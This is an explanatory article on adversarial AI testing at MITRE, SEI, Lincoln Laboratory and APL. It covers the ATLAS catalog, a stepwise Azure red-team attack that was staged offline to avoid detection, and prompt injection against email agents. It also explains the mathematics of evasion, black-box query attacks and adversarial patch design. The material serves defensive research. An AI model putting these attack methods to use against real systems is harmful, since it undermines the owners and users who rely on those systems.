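# Adversarial AI testing at MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute, Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory

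## The four research centers and the attacks they study

Adversarial AI testing is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. A group that plays the attacker is called an AI red team. The field behind this practice, adversarial machine learning, studies how an attacker can deliberately make a learned model fail and how to prevent that. The subject matters to armed forces because opponents have good reason to interfere with their AI systems. The US Army, for example, increasingly uses AI for intelligence and for command and control, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2025).

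Four nonprofit research centers do much of the US defense establishment's public work on adversarial AI testing: MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Much of their work is secret or unpublished. Outsiders can judge only what a center and its government funders chose to release, and some of that is the center's description of itself.

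### The centers

SEI and Lincoln Laboratory are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), privately run organizations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The sponsoring agency holds the main contract and oversees the center, though other agencies may also pay for tasks. MITRE is a corporation that runs several FFRDCs. APL is a university affiliated research center (UARC), a university organization that keeps core technical skills available to the Defense Department under a long-term contract.

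| Center | Parent body | Type | Main sponsor | Size | Role in adversarial AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | None; an independent nonprofit | Operator of six FFRDCs | Defense Department, for its defense FFRDC | Roughly 9,000 to 10,000 staff | Testing systems and recording attacks |
| SEI | Carnegie Mellon University | FFRDC | Defense Department | Hundreds of staff (order of magnitude) | Responding to reported flaws |
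| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | FFRDC | Defense Department, through an Air Force contract | 4,582 people, including 441 subcontractors | Research, above all on measuring robustness |
| APL | Johns Hopkins University | UARC | US Navy | Thousands of staff (order of magnitude) | Research on patches, sensors and backdoors |

MITRE operates six of the country's 42 FFRDCs, by its own count (MITRE, 2026), and their sponsors include civilian bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Treasury. The most relevant here is the National Security Engineering Center, which works for the Defense Department. An Air Force contract for that center, awarded without competition and due to run to September 30, 2026, has a ceiling of $583.9 million, according to a department notice of August 2025 copied by the contract database HigherGov. Defense work accounts for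 $1.32 billion of MITRE's $1.79 billion in revenue, according to Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026), a trade-press ranking of government contractors. The same ranking gives a round 10,000 employees, but an older MITRE page with revenue figures for 2022 gives "9000+", so the current headcount is uncertain.

Lincoln Laboratory ended fiscal year 2025 with 893 active research programs and received 94 percent of its funding from the Defense Department (called the Department of War in some recent documents). Very little of this work visibly concerns attacks on AI. The impact report describes Army colonel Ian Fleischmann, a visiting fellow who came to study how the Army should reorganize to protect its AI systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Organization of Technical Groups* (2025) lists a group for AI technology and another for assessing cyber systems in the cyber division, but no group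 there with adversarial AI in its title. That is weak evidence either way, since staff can do such work in a group with a general name.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives three reasons for the government to use such centers rather than its own staff or a vendor: it develops what neither in-house staff nor contractors could supply as effectively, it keeps expertise in place over decades, and it is not allowed to compete with private industry. MITRE (2025) also cites institutional memory and the absence of commercial conflicts of interest. The argument is especially strong for attack testing, because a vendor testing its own product has an incentive not to search thoroughly for flaws. But the centers are making this argument for themselves, and freedom from commercial interests does not make them independent of the agency that pays them.

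### Kinds of attack

The vocabulary comes from a taxonomy published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It leaves out ordinary break-ins, such as an attack on the server that hosts a model, though AI systems are vulnerable to those too.

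In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model in use so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers demonstrated evasion attacks against spam filters in 2004 and against deep neural networks for images about a decade later. Some evasion attacks use physical objects. One team printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition systems, and another stuck black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a sign classifier. Attackers can also place a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, in a scene to make a vision model err.

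Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods common in the research literature. A red team that tries only sophisticated attacks could miss the simpler ones an adversary would try first.

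Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples to make the finished model behave as the attacker wants. Some poisoning degrades the whole model, which its owner can usually notice from a drop in ordinary accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen inputs and is much harder to defend against. Outsiders have poisoned models that keep learning from public input. Around 2016, for example, spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

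A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published backdoor poisoning attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The model learned to associate the patch with that class and then classified any image with the patch as that class. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the input in the field, unless the attacker controls the training code or the model itself. A good trigger is rare in normal use, so ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to find one.

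In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries to a model and uses the answers to work out its structure or its parameters (the numbers learned in training). Vassilev and colleagues note that exact recovery through queries is impossible in general. An attacker rarely needs an exact copy, however. Researchers got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training an imitation of its model and using the imitation to plan an attack on the real one.

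Another attack, prompt injection, targets applications that use language models. The application combines its own trusted instructions with text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or a user's message, and the attacker hides instructions in that text.

### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that a change too slight to notice can overturn a model's output. The arithmetic of a linear classifier makes it less so. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and compares the total with zero:

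score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A grayscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size, ignoring their signs, and the attacker may shift each pixel by 0.02, which is about five steps on the usual scale of 256 gray levels.

The worst direction is easy to find. Where the weight is positive, the attacker lowers the pixel, and where it is negative, the attacker raises it. Every one of the 10,000 products then pushes the score down. The average push is only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together they come to

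10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

How much a change of 2 matters depends on the model. In a logistic classifier, a common kind that turns the score into a probability, a score of +1 means 73 percent confidence that the picture shows, for example, a vehicle. Subtracting 2 from the score lowers the confidence to 27 percent.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If every weight has size exactly 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as far as in the attack. So good results on noisy pictures are not evidence that a model will withstand an attacker.

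The attacker can also make large, visible changes to a few pixels instead of invisible changes to all of them. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 pixels, or 4 percent, start at mid-gray and the attacker turns each one fully black or fully white, whichever moves the score in the direction the attacker wants. With weights of the same size, the score moves by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5, which is again 2. A patch attack works in roughly this way.

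Neural networks are not linear, but they are roughly linear over a small enough range. The gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each input changes, takes the place of the weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method moves every input one step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many steps and brings the input back within the allowed limit after each one. These methods do not explain why trained models are so vulnerable. One possible explanation that Vassilev and colleagues report is that vision models rely on image features that do not match what people perceive.

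### What the attacker knows

The calculation above requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights, design and training data has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. NIST calls these cases gray-box.

Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than one might expect. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search for the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by building a substitute model, attacking it with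 full knowledge of how it works, and using the result against the target. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries.

The meaning of a test result depends on the tester's level of access. White-box tests probe the worst case, an unusually well-informed attacker. Black-box tests are closer to an ordinary attack, and a system that survives one has withstood a single team with a limited number of queries. It may still fail against someone who has stolen the model.

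Good results should also be read cautiously because the learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the kind that modern cryptography can offer. Most defenses are trusted only because they have withstood attacks so far, and many were soon broken. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers designed attacks to fit 13 published defenses and got around every one. Some methods give mathematical guarantees, but only within set limits on the attacker, and they reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computing.

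### Research, testing and response

People often use "red teaming" for three activities that answer different questions. The stickers on the road sign help to separate them.

Researchers who study attacks test whether a kind of attack can work at all. They choose the model and the conditions, and they produce a method or a paper. For example, they can show that stickers defeat a sign classifier without establishing whether any car on the road would miss a stop sign.

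Testing a particular system addresses that open question. A tester would need the car's actual camera and software, realistic distances and lighting, and knowledge of what happens after a misreading, since a map or a second sensor might catch the mistake. The findings go to the system's owner and may never be made public, especially if the system is a weapon.

Response begins after somebody has found a flaw. Responders confirm it, tell the supplier, find out who else uses the same component, and decide when to warn the public. A responder might never invent an attack. A low number of reports does not show that flaws are rare, because the number also depends on who is looking and who bothers to report.

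APL and Lincoln Laboratory are best documented for their research. APL has published experiments on patches and backdoors, and Lincoln Laboratory's public work tends to focus on measuring how much disturbance a model can tolerate.

SEI has the clearest record on response. Its CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, and in November 2023 SEI established a counterpart for AI, the AI Security Incident Response Team. Anyone who discovers an attack on an AI system, or a weakness in one, can report it through the same CERT website, according to the founding announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team's remit also includes research, so the activities do not divide exactly by center.

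MITRE's best-documented work is testing. It treats attack tests as part of AI assurance, which MITRE's *AI Assurance* defines as discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout the life of an AI-enabled system. Its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which MITRE itself credits with setting "the gold standard" for assurance, does the testing. The tools it presents there include Dioptra, a software platform for assessing AI models, and ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks. ATLAS includes both real incidents and demonstrations by researchers, which are different kinds of evidence. The Proofpoint case is one of the demonstrations.

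## How MITRE's assurance lab tests a system and records attacks

On March 25, 2024, MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia. According to MITRE's opening announcement (2024), the lab's mission is to find and reduce critical risks in AI-enabled systems, because government decision makers need to know that a system's risks are acceptable before they adopt it. The lab served federal agencies first, and private companies could use it later, according to Tysons Reporter's *Federal research nonprofit opens lab for evaluating artificial intelligence at Tysons HQ* (2024). The lab works on systems at any stage, from idea to prototype to equipment already in the field, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*.

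Attacks are only part of what the lab looks for. MITRE (2024) lists seven qualities to check: whether a system is secure, safe, reliable, robust, interpretable, privacy-enhanced and equitable. Attack testing belongs mainly under "secure", which means nobody can tamper with the system, steal it or easily get around it. "Robust" means the system performs in varying conditions, such as poor light, but researchers in adversarial machine learning often use the word for resistance to deliberate attack. So if MITRE reports that it tested a system's robustness, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone attacked the system.

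### From risk discovery to a management plan

MITRE divides the lab's work into discovery, evaluation and management. The main product is an AI assurance plan, which the system's owner is supposed to keep following after the lab's staff have finished.

Discovery starts with a specific technology and use, because the same face-matching software carries different risks at a border crossing and on a phone. Staff work out what could go wrong and what the system is worth to the people it affects. They compare the proposed use with similar ones to decide which risks deserve attention first. They also begin the assurance plan and set its milestones. At this stage, they can use ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI, to see what an attacker might try.

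In the evaluation stage, staff estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. To get numbers for these estimates, they may run the system in an isolated environment at MITRE, test it on internal or artificial data, or observe people using it. The lab's methods include simulation, red teaming and tests for bias, according to FedScoop's *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*. Artificial data is convenient when the real data is secret or personal, but the results then depend on how closely it resembles the data the system will process in use.

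The management step turns the results into a plan that sets out how to reduce each risk, what to monitor and who should be responsible. The plan also covers problems that MITRE regards as inevitable, such as model drift, in which a model gets worse as real-world conditions become less like its training data. The owner has to repeat the assurance process for as long as the system is in use.

The lab also has a guide to AI red teaming, which MITRE describes as simulating "adverse conditions" on real AI-enabled systems to find their vulnerabilities. This is broader than the usual meaning because adverse conditions can include things like fog, which involve no adversary. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a policy memo from the previous month, uses the stricter sense and bases the practice on "adversarial thinking". According to the memo, fixing the flaws a red team finds makes a system "safer"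 only in the areas the team investigated. Updates can introduce new flaws, so MITRE recommends testing throughout a system's life.

MITRE also argues in the memo that a red team should consider much more than the model. Attackers can target the people who work with an AI system and any part of its supply chain, including training data and the software that runs the model. A red team that receives only a copy of the model can't test most of this.

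### Equipment and computing

Much of the lab's special equipment is for studying people and AI together. The Human-Centered AI Test Harness is a portable, web-based platform that automatically takes measurements while people work with an AI system. The lab also has two instrumented rooms where staff can simulate a mission and observe participants. Staff can synchronize the rooms with the harness, so they can match what the AI displayed with what a person did next.

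This matters for attack testing because the effect of a model's error often depends on the operator. An alert operator may notice that a vehicle has disappeared from a display, but one who has learned to trust the system may not look. Testers who measure only the model's accuracy can't tell these cases apart.

Staff can experiment with language models and build prototypes for an agency's purposes in the lab's Secure Integrated Research Environment (SIREN). Another tool uses a language model to help procurement staff analyze vendors' answers to requests for information. The lab also has a knowledge base of metrics, datasets and methods for investigators, and it tries out commercial assurance tools to see whether they are useful.

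The overview lists three computing resources: a shared cluster of graphics processors for development, a second cluster for large jobs, and the Federal AI Sandbox. The sandbox, in Ashburn, Virginia, has 248 Nvidia H100 processors and a stated speed of one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. A fact sheet from MITRE (2024) gives its launch date as the fourth quarter of 2024, so it was not yet running when the lab listed it in August. MITRE bought this much computing power to train large language models for government tasks. Attacks on an image classifier need far less, so the sandbox's size doesn't show how much attack testing the lab does.

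### Three civilian cases

MITRE describes three completed cases in the August 2024 overview. All of them are civilian, and two come from healthcare.

The first is a microscope for diagnosing cancer. A company had added an AI model that marks its findings in the pathologist's view through an augmented-reality display. MITRE's team studied how pathologists ordinarily use a microscope and wrote software to alter the images in the ways that real use might. The software changed the focus and lighting, added the colored fringes that lenses can produce, and darkened the edges of the images. The model then had trouble identifying cells that might be cancerous. MITRE gave the company a report on the risks and possible remedies and suggested refining the product before any clinical use.

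MITRE published this unfavorable result but left out the company's name and how much performance fell. The test covered blur and bad lighting, which happen by accident, but did not include an attacker searching for the change that does the most damage. In the linear example earlier, random changes moved the model's score a hundredth as far as a deliberate attack of the same size. A later version of the microscope could therefore pass all of MITRE's image tests and still be easy to attack.

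The second case concerns systems that check driver's licenses and passports, for example at airports. MITRE identified several risks. The systems might not consistently capture usable images of documents and faces, and face matching might work better for some demographic groups than for others. People might be unable to tell how a system reached its decision, and staff who misjudge its reliability might rely on it too much or hardly use it.

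One finding in this case does concern deliberate deception, because the document checks were vulnerable to falsified data. MITRE suggested that high-security sites look up each document in an online database. This leaves the AI model unchanged and adds evidence that a forger can't change by altering the card. MITRE doesn't say in the overview how many false documents its team tried or how often they passed, so the size of the weakness is unknown.

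The third case, a hospital robot, shows the process most fully. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and installed its own software for moving around and measuring vital signs without contact. The robot finds a patient's room, checks who the patient is, moves into position, takes and records the measurements, and returns to its starting point. The team identified 58 risks and ranked them. The top two were identifying the wrong patient and getting lost. To reduce the first, the team combined several checks that hospitals already use, such as wristbands, names and dates of birth. To reduce the second, it added more software to work out the robot's position.

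An attacker could exploit either hazard, for example by swapping wristbands, but MITRE presents both as safety problems. It gives no error rates from before or after the changes. MITRE was assessing a system that contained its own software, so the case illustrates the method better than it illustrates independent testing.

The cases are good evidence that the lab looks for failures in whole systems and proposes practical remedies, but weak evidence that it is skilled at attacking AI. They also don't show what the lab does for the armed forces, though MITRE's current description lists defense first among the fields it serves. The overview appeared five months after the lab opened, and the lab's mix of work may have changed since. In its memo, MITRE urges the government to publish red-team reports where appropriate.

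The choice of cases may also reflect MITRE's plan to make the lab a model for others. MITRE wants similar labs across the country to form a network, and the first example it gives is a healthcare AI assurance lab at UMass, which it dates to April 10, 2024.

### The Defense Department's AI red team

Mikel Rodriguez, a computer vision researcher and former managing director at MITRE Labs, is the main public source for MITRE's role in a military AI red team. He writes on his website that he "built and led the Department of Defense's AI Red Team," co-created ATLAS, and led more than 200 scientists at MITRE. He also writes that the red team focused on AI systems already in use.

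Two other biographies support the claim. UT Austin's *Mikel Rodriguez* states that Rodriguez led the Defense Department's AI red team while he was a director at MITRE. RSA Conference's *Dr. Mikel Rodriguez* places the team at the Joint AI Center, then the department's central office for AI. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It does show that he made the claim openly while he held the job, when colleagues at the department could have objected.

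In September 2021 Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer who had studied adversarial machine learning as a fellow at Lincoln Laboratory, published *Why the Department of Defense Should Create an AI Red Team*. DeHenre (2021) wrote that industry had led the military's adoption of AI, but that the department itself had to take charge of adversarial machine learning. The article appears to conflict with the existence of the Joint AI Center's red team, but that team may have served only the center and had no authority over the rest of the department. It may also have been little known, or have begun after the article was published.

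MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure* describes an AI red team with a different purpose, which is to respond to people who might fool the machine learning that the country's infrastructure increasingly relies on. "AI red team" may therefore have referred to more than one group at MITRE, or to one group with several customers.

The team's military results are harder to trace. Rodriguez writes on his website that his team at MITRE documented AI systems that were vulnerable to evasion, data poisoning and model copying, and that had ordinary software flaws. He names no military system and gives no success rates. His account makes it likely that the team existed and did real work, but readers can't judge from it how good the work was or whether the department fixed the problems the team found.

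Rodriguez later led AI red teaming at Google DeepMind. He returned to MITRE as a fellow in July 2025 (MITRE, 2025). Earlier in his career, he was the founding technical architect of Project Maven, the Defense Department's program for applying AI to imagery, according to his Oak Ridge National Laboratory speaker profile, *Mikel Rodriguez PhD*.

### ATLAS, a catalog of attacks

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Security staff who know ATT&CK can therefore read about attacks on AI in a familiar format.

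In the catalog, a tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in an attack, such as gaining access to a model. A technique is a way to reach that goal, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. Mitigations are measures that may prevent a technique from working. Case studies list techniques in the order somebody used them.

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021. The first version on the site had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's release note, *June 2021* (2021). The overlap makes sense because someone who attacks an AI system often has to do what any other intruder does, such as find a way into a network and steal files. ATLAS puts these ordinary break-ins, which NIST's taxonomy leaves out, in the same sequence as the attack on the model.

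The catalog has grown quickly since September 2025, when MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reported 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Two later counts come from outside MITRE. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, takes its November 2025 figures from MITRE's change log. EC-Council, a training and certification company, gives higher figures without a date.

| Count | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
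|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021, from MITRE | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| September 2025, from MITRE | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025, from Vectra AI | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Undated, from EC-Council | 16 | 170 | Not given separately | 35 | 57 |

The last row probably counts techniques and sub-techniques together. Counted that way, the November 2025 total was 140, so the rise to 170 is much smaller than it looks. Mitigations have grown far more slowly than attacks.

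### One attack, step by step

Microsoft's red team once attacked an AI service on Azure, the company's own cloud platform, and the exercise became an ATLAS case study. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of the record on a third-party website, divides the attack into eight steps. By the fifth, the team already had the target model and its data, and so had white-box access. The remaining steps were these:

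| Step | Tactic | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Used the model and data to craft adversarial inputs offline |
| 6 | AI Model Access | Reached the live model through an exposed API, an interface that accepts requests from other programs |
| 7 | AI Attack Staging | Sent the inputs to the live system to check that they worked |
| 8 | Impact | Sent the inputs again and evaded the model |

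Step 5 is the kind of white-box calculation described in the previous section. The team did it offline, so the service received no suspicious queries while they developed the attack. Step 7 was still necessary because a live service may run a newer version of the model or process inputs before the model receives them, and either difference could cause an attack that worked on a copy to fail.

A defender can learn more from the sequence of steps than from the fact that the model failed. The best opportunity to stop the attack came before step 5, when better protection of the model and its data would have denied the team white-box access. The next came at steps 6 and 7, when the team had to send inputs to a system that its owner could monitor. Protecting the model files would not have been enough, since black-box attacks can also succeed, but it would have forced the team to do more work and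 made the attack easier to detect.

MITRE's AI red team contributed a similar case with a physical element. The team attacked a commercial face identification service, aiming for a targeted misclassification, in which the system gives a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. This is harder than just making the system fail. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* breaks the operation into ten steps. The team alternated ordinary intrusion techniques, such as finding valid accounts and running code through an API, with attacks specific to machine learning.

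This is the clearest public example of MITRE staff attacking a working AI product rather than testing how it performs in poor conditions. In the record, it is an exercise dated 2020, four years before the lab opened. MITRE both carried out the attack and maintains the catalog that describes it.

Defenders can rehearse some catalogued attacks with software. In early 2023 the ATLAS team released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, for Caldera, a MITRE tool that imitates an intruder's behavior, according to a MITRE fact sheet (2023). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes more recent work, a set of automated scripts that MITRE wrote to carry out a prompt injection attack on an organization's chatbot. The scripts can run against different language models, and MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera.

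### How an attack gets into the catalog

Anyone can propose a technique, mitigation, case study or correction through the ATLAS website. MITRE now publishes updates every month, and the September 2025 update included a user-submitted case study. For major events, MITRE analyzes the incident and gives defensive advice in a Rapid Response Report, without waiting for the usual cycle. Cunningham and Dotter describe these processes but not the standard of proof that a submission has to meet.

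Companies also contribute through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. In the phase that ended with the April 2026 updates, the project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. These members have direct experience of attacks on business software. Few are likely to know much about attacks on a drone's camera, and those that do may not be free to share what they know.

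Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, since a public report can embarrass them or help the next attacker. In its 2023 fact sheet, MITRE said it was well placed to create secure ways of reporting AI incidents and was building on its past work on protected or anonymized threat reporting within its community. It was also working with industry and academic partners on the AI Risk Database, a tool for finding weaknesses in publicly available models. In March 2023 the ATLAS team started a NATO exploratory team on threats to AI-enabled systems, which brought allied governments into the discussion.

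An organization may disclose more if MITRE keeps its name confidential, but outsiders are then less able to check the account. Outsiders can inspect only the public case studies, which may not be typical of what MITRE hears in private.

### AI agents and the AI Breach Challenge

Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents, which take actions for a user through other software. An attack that makes an ordinary chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent take a harmful action, if the agent can send mail or change files. MITRE and the security company Zenity developed a set of techniques for attacks on agents, which MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025.

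An unsigned web profile, *MITRE Corporation*, lists further additions to the catalog in early 2026, including one on publishing a poisoned tool for agents to use and another on escaping from a restricted environment to the host computer. It also attributes seven new techniques to an investigation of OpenClaw dated February 9, 2026. But its totals for the catalog match those of November 2025, so some of its information may be out of date. The account by Cunningham and Dotter is more reliable and confirms that the catalog expanded to cover agents, but it doesn't include these details.

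MITRE is also building its own agent to answer questions about the catalog. Cunningham and Dotter described it as planned in May 2026, and MITRE now has a public code repository for it. The agent uses the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, a searchable map of how the entries relate to one another.

The AI Breach Challenge, a competition that Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) is organizing with MITRE, may provide the next evidence about agents. NICT announced it on October 14, 2026. The first event, on email agents, will take place on December 16 and 17, 2026, at George Mason University's Mason Square in Arlington, Virginia. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the details from NICT's announcement and the official website in *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (2026).

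Competing teams will attack an agent in a simulated workplace with a mail server, a calendar and a contact list. The agent acts with a user's permissions, so it can read, write and send mail, manage appointments and look up contacts. The teams will try to make it do something its user did not intend or give them access to protected information. Prompt injection is an obvious approach, since an attacker can hide instructions in a message for the agent to read.

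The contest lasts 24 hours, from noon to noon. Teams of two to four people must start and finish at the venue but can work remotely overnight. Security NEXT's *NICTとMITRE、AIエージェントの脆弱性探索競技を12月に開催* (2026) also describes this format. Entry is free, but contestants pay for their own travel. They need no experience in AI or security, and they may use AI tools as long as the registered members direct the work. They may not attack anything outside the contest systems, and they must report any unintended way in they find instead of exploiting it.

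Unlike a single red team, a contest has many groups attack the same target under the same rules, so the organizers can see which methods several teams discover independently and which defenses hold up against all of them. NICT wants to learn where existing protections fail and will use the results in its research on defenses. It also plans later contests on other kinds of agents.

The organizers hope to attract researchers and professional red-teamers as well as students and young professionals, but an agent that withstands 24 hours of their attacks may still not withstand a patient, well-funded adversary. A successful attack will be easier to interpret, though the result will apply to an agent and an office that the organizers configured themselves. NICT and MITRE have said only that they may publish a report on the main findings, so the public may learn little. The tasks and scoring rules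 are to appear before the event.

The contest builds on existing cooperation. Justin Lieffers, a senior AI security engineer at MITRE, spoke at a US–Japanese workshop on AI security that NICT held in January (NICT, 2026). NICT's slides on its security evaluation of language models also cite an ATLAS case study, so the catalog already influences what another government's researchers test.

### What the catalog leaves out

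ATLAS has mixed real incidents with demonstrations from the beginning. MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, from the catalog's predecessor, lists 11 cases. They include the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public taught to post abuse, as well as the Azure exercise and MITRE's own attack on face identification. MITRE introduced the list as evidence that attacks were now "being seen in-the-wild". Only some of the cases support that claim, since a red team's exercise is not an attack in the wild.

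In September 2025 MITRE made the difference easier to see by adding a maturity rating for each technique, which users can filter the catalog by. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. Vectra AI and EC-Council still blur the distinction by describing all the case studies as "real-world". The rating does not measure how often attackers use a technique, so one that a single attacker used once is rated "realized", the same as one that criminals use every day.

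The most expensive incident that MITRE cites is in the 2023 fact sheet, which describes losses of more than $77 million from "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system" at a foreign tax authority. That description could mislead readers, because this appears to be the case that the older list calls a camera hijack. If so, the attackers controlled the images reaching the software and did not need a printed pattern or disguise to fool a working camera. It was a serious attack on an AI-enabled system, but it is poor evidence about the threat from adversarial patches.

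ATLAS includes physical attacks on sensors under a sub-technique called Physical Countermeasures. *Physical Countermeasures*, an entry in MITRE's companion catalog of defenses, D3FEND, says the sub-technique covers patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and light bulbs that interfere with a sensor. The entry combines two different problems. A printed pattern misleads the model that interprets the picture while the camera works normally, so retraining the model might help. A laser can damage the picture itself, which would leave even a perfect model without the information it needs and may call for a filter or a second sensor. The examples in the definition are all visual and don't include radar or sonar.

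There is also little evidence behind the entry. A copy on PromptRiskDB rates the technique as "demonstrated" and links it to MITRE's face identification exercise, but lists no mitigation for it. The companion catalog has no defensive information for the entry yet either. Defenses may exist that these databases don't list, but a military user who consulted ATLAS about a camera on a vehicle would find a general warning and little practical help. Experiments with printed patches and real cameras, including MITRE's own APRICOT dataset, provide more detailed evidence.

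## Attacks on cameras and other sensors: experiments at APL and MITRE

An attacker who wants to fool a camera in the field usually can't alter the pixels of its pictures, only the objects in front of it. The attacker also can't choose where the camera will be. A pattern calculated for one photograph tends to stop working once printed, because the camera then captures it from a different angle and distance and in different light. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), a study by MITRE staff, describes a technique called expectation over transformation as the key to overcoming this problem.

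### How to make an adversarial patch

The attacker simulates field conditions while designing the patch. The attacker first chooses the wrong answer that the model should give, such as "toaster", then digitally pastes a patch with any starting pattern into a batch of ordinary photographs, at a random position, size and angle in each. The model processes the altered photographs, and the attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the average probability the model gives to "toaster". The attacker adjusts the patch to raise that average, then repeats the process with new photographs and random placements. MITRE's team repeated this cycle 500 times for each patch.

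Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, a study from APL, express the goal in a formula that amounts to this:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ P(y′ | A(t(p), x)) ], with x drawn from X and t drawn from T

The patch is p, and x is a photograph from a collection X. The transformation t, drawn from a range T, might turn the patch by 20 degrees and shrink it to a quarter of the picture's width. A pastes the transformed patch t(p) into the photograph. P is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, y′. E is the expectation, or average, over the random draws, and "arg max" means that p̂ is the patch with the highest average probability. T can also include changes in lighting, but the APL and MITRE teams varied only position, size and angle when they designed their patches.

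An invented example shows why the choice of T matters. Suppose patch A produces the chosen answer with probability 0.98 when upright but only 0.05 at each of three other angles, while patch B produces it with probability 0.60 at all four. A's average is 0.28 and B's is 0.60, so an attacker who includes all four angles in T ends up with B. But A is the better patch if the camera will always see it upright, so the attacker has to predict the viewing angles when setting T.

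### APL's experiments with size, angle and position

Fendley and colleagues measured how well adversarial patches work when they appear at sizes or angles outside the range they were designed for. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that gives each picture a single label, with white-box access. They picked 100 target labels at random, designed a patch for each, and tested each patch on 512 pictures. They restricted the range of sizes or angles during design and used the full range during testing. They inserted all the patches digitally and printed none.

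Size had the largest effect on a patch's success, which fell steeply once the patch was less than 30 percent as wide as the picture, or 9 percent of its area. Patches designed at large sizes were also more likely to keep working when shrunk than small ones were when enlarged. The team's explanation is that the optimization relies less on any one pixel when a patch has many, and produces coarse patterns that survive at low resolution.

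Thirty percent is a demanding requirement. At a distance of 10 meters, a camera with a 60-degree field of view captures a strip about 11.5 meters wide, so the patch would have to be about 3.5 meters across. Smaller patches can fool an object detector, which examines parts of the picture separately, but MITRE's photographs later showed that size still matters.

To test rotation, the team kept the patch size fixed and widened the range of angles used in design. A patch designed for a wide range had a lower success rate at its best angle than a patch designed for a narrow range, but a higher average over all angles. One possible reason is that a detail that helps when the patch is upright may hurt when it is sideways.

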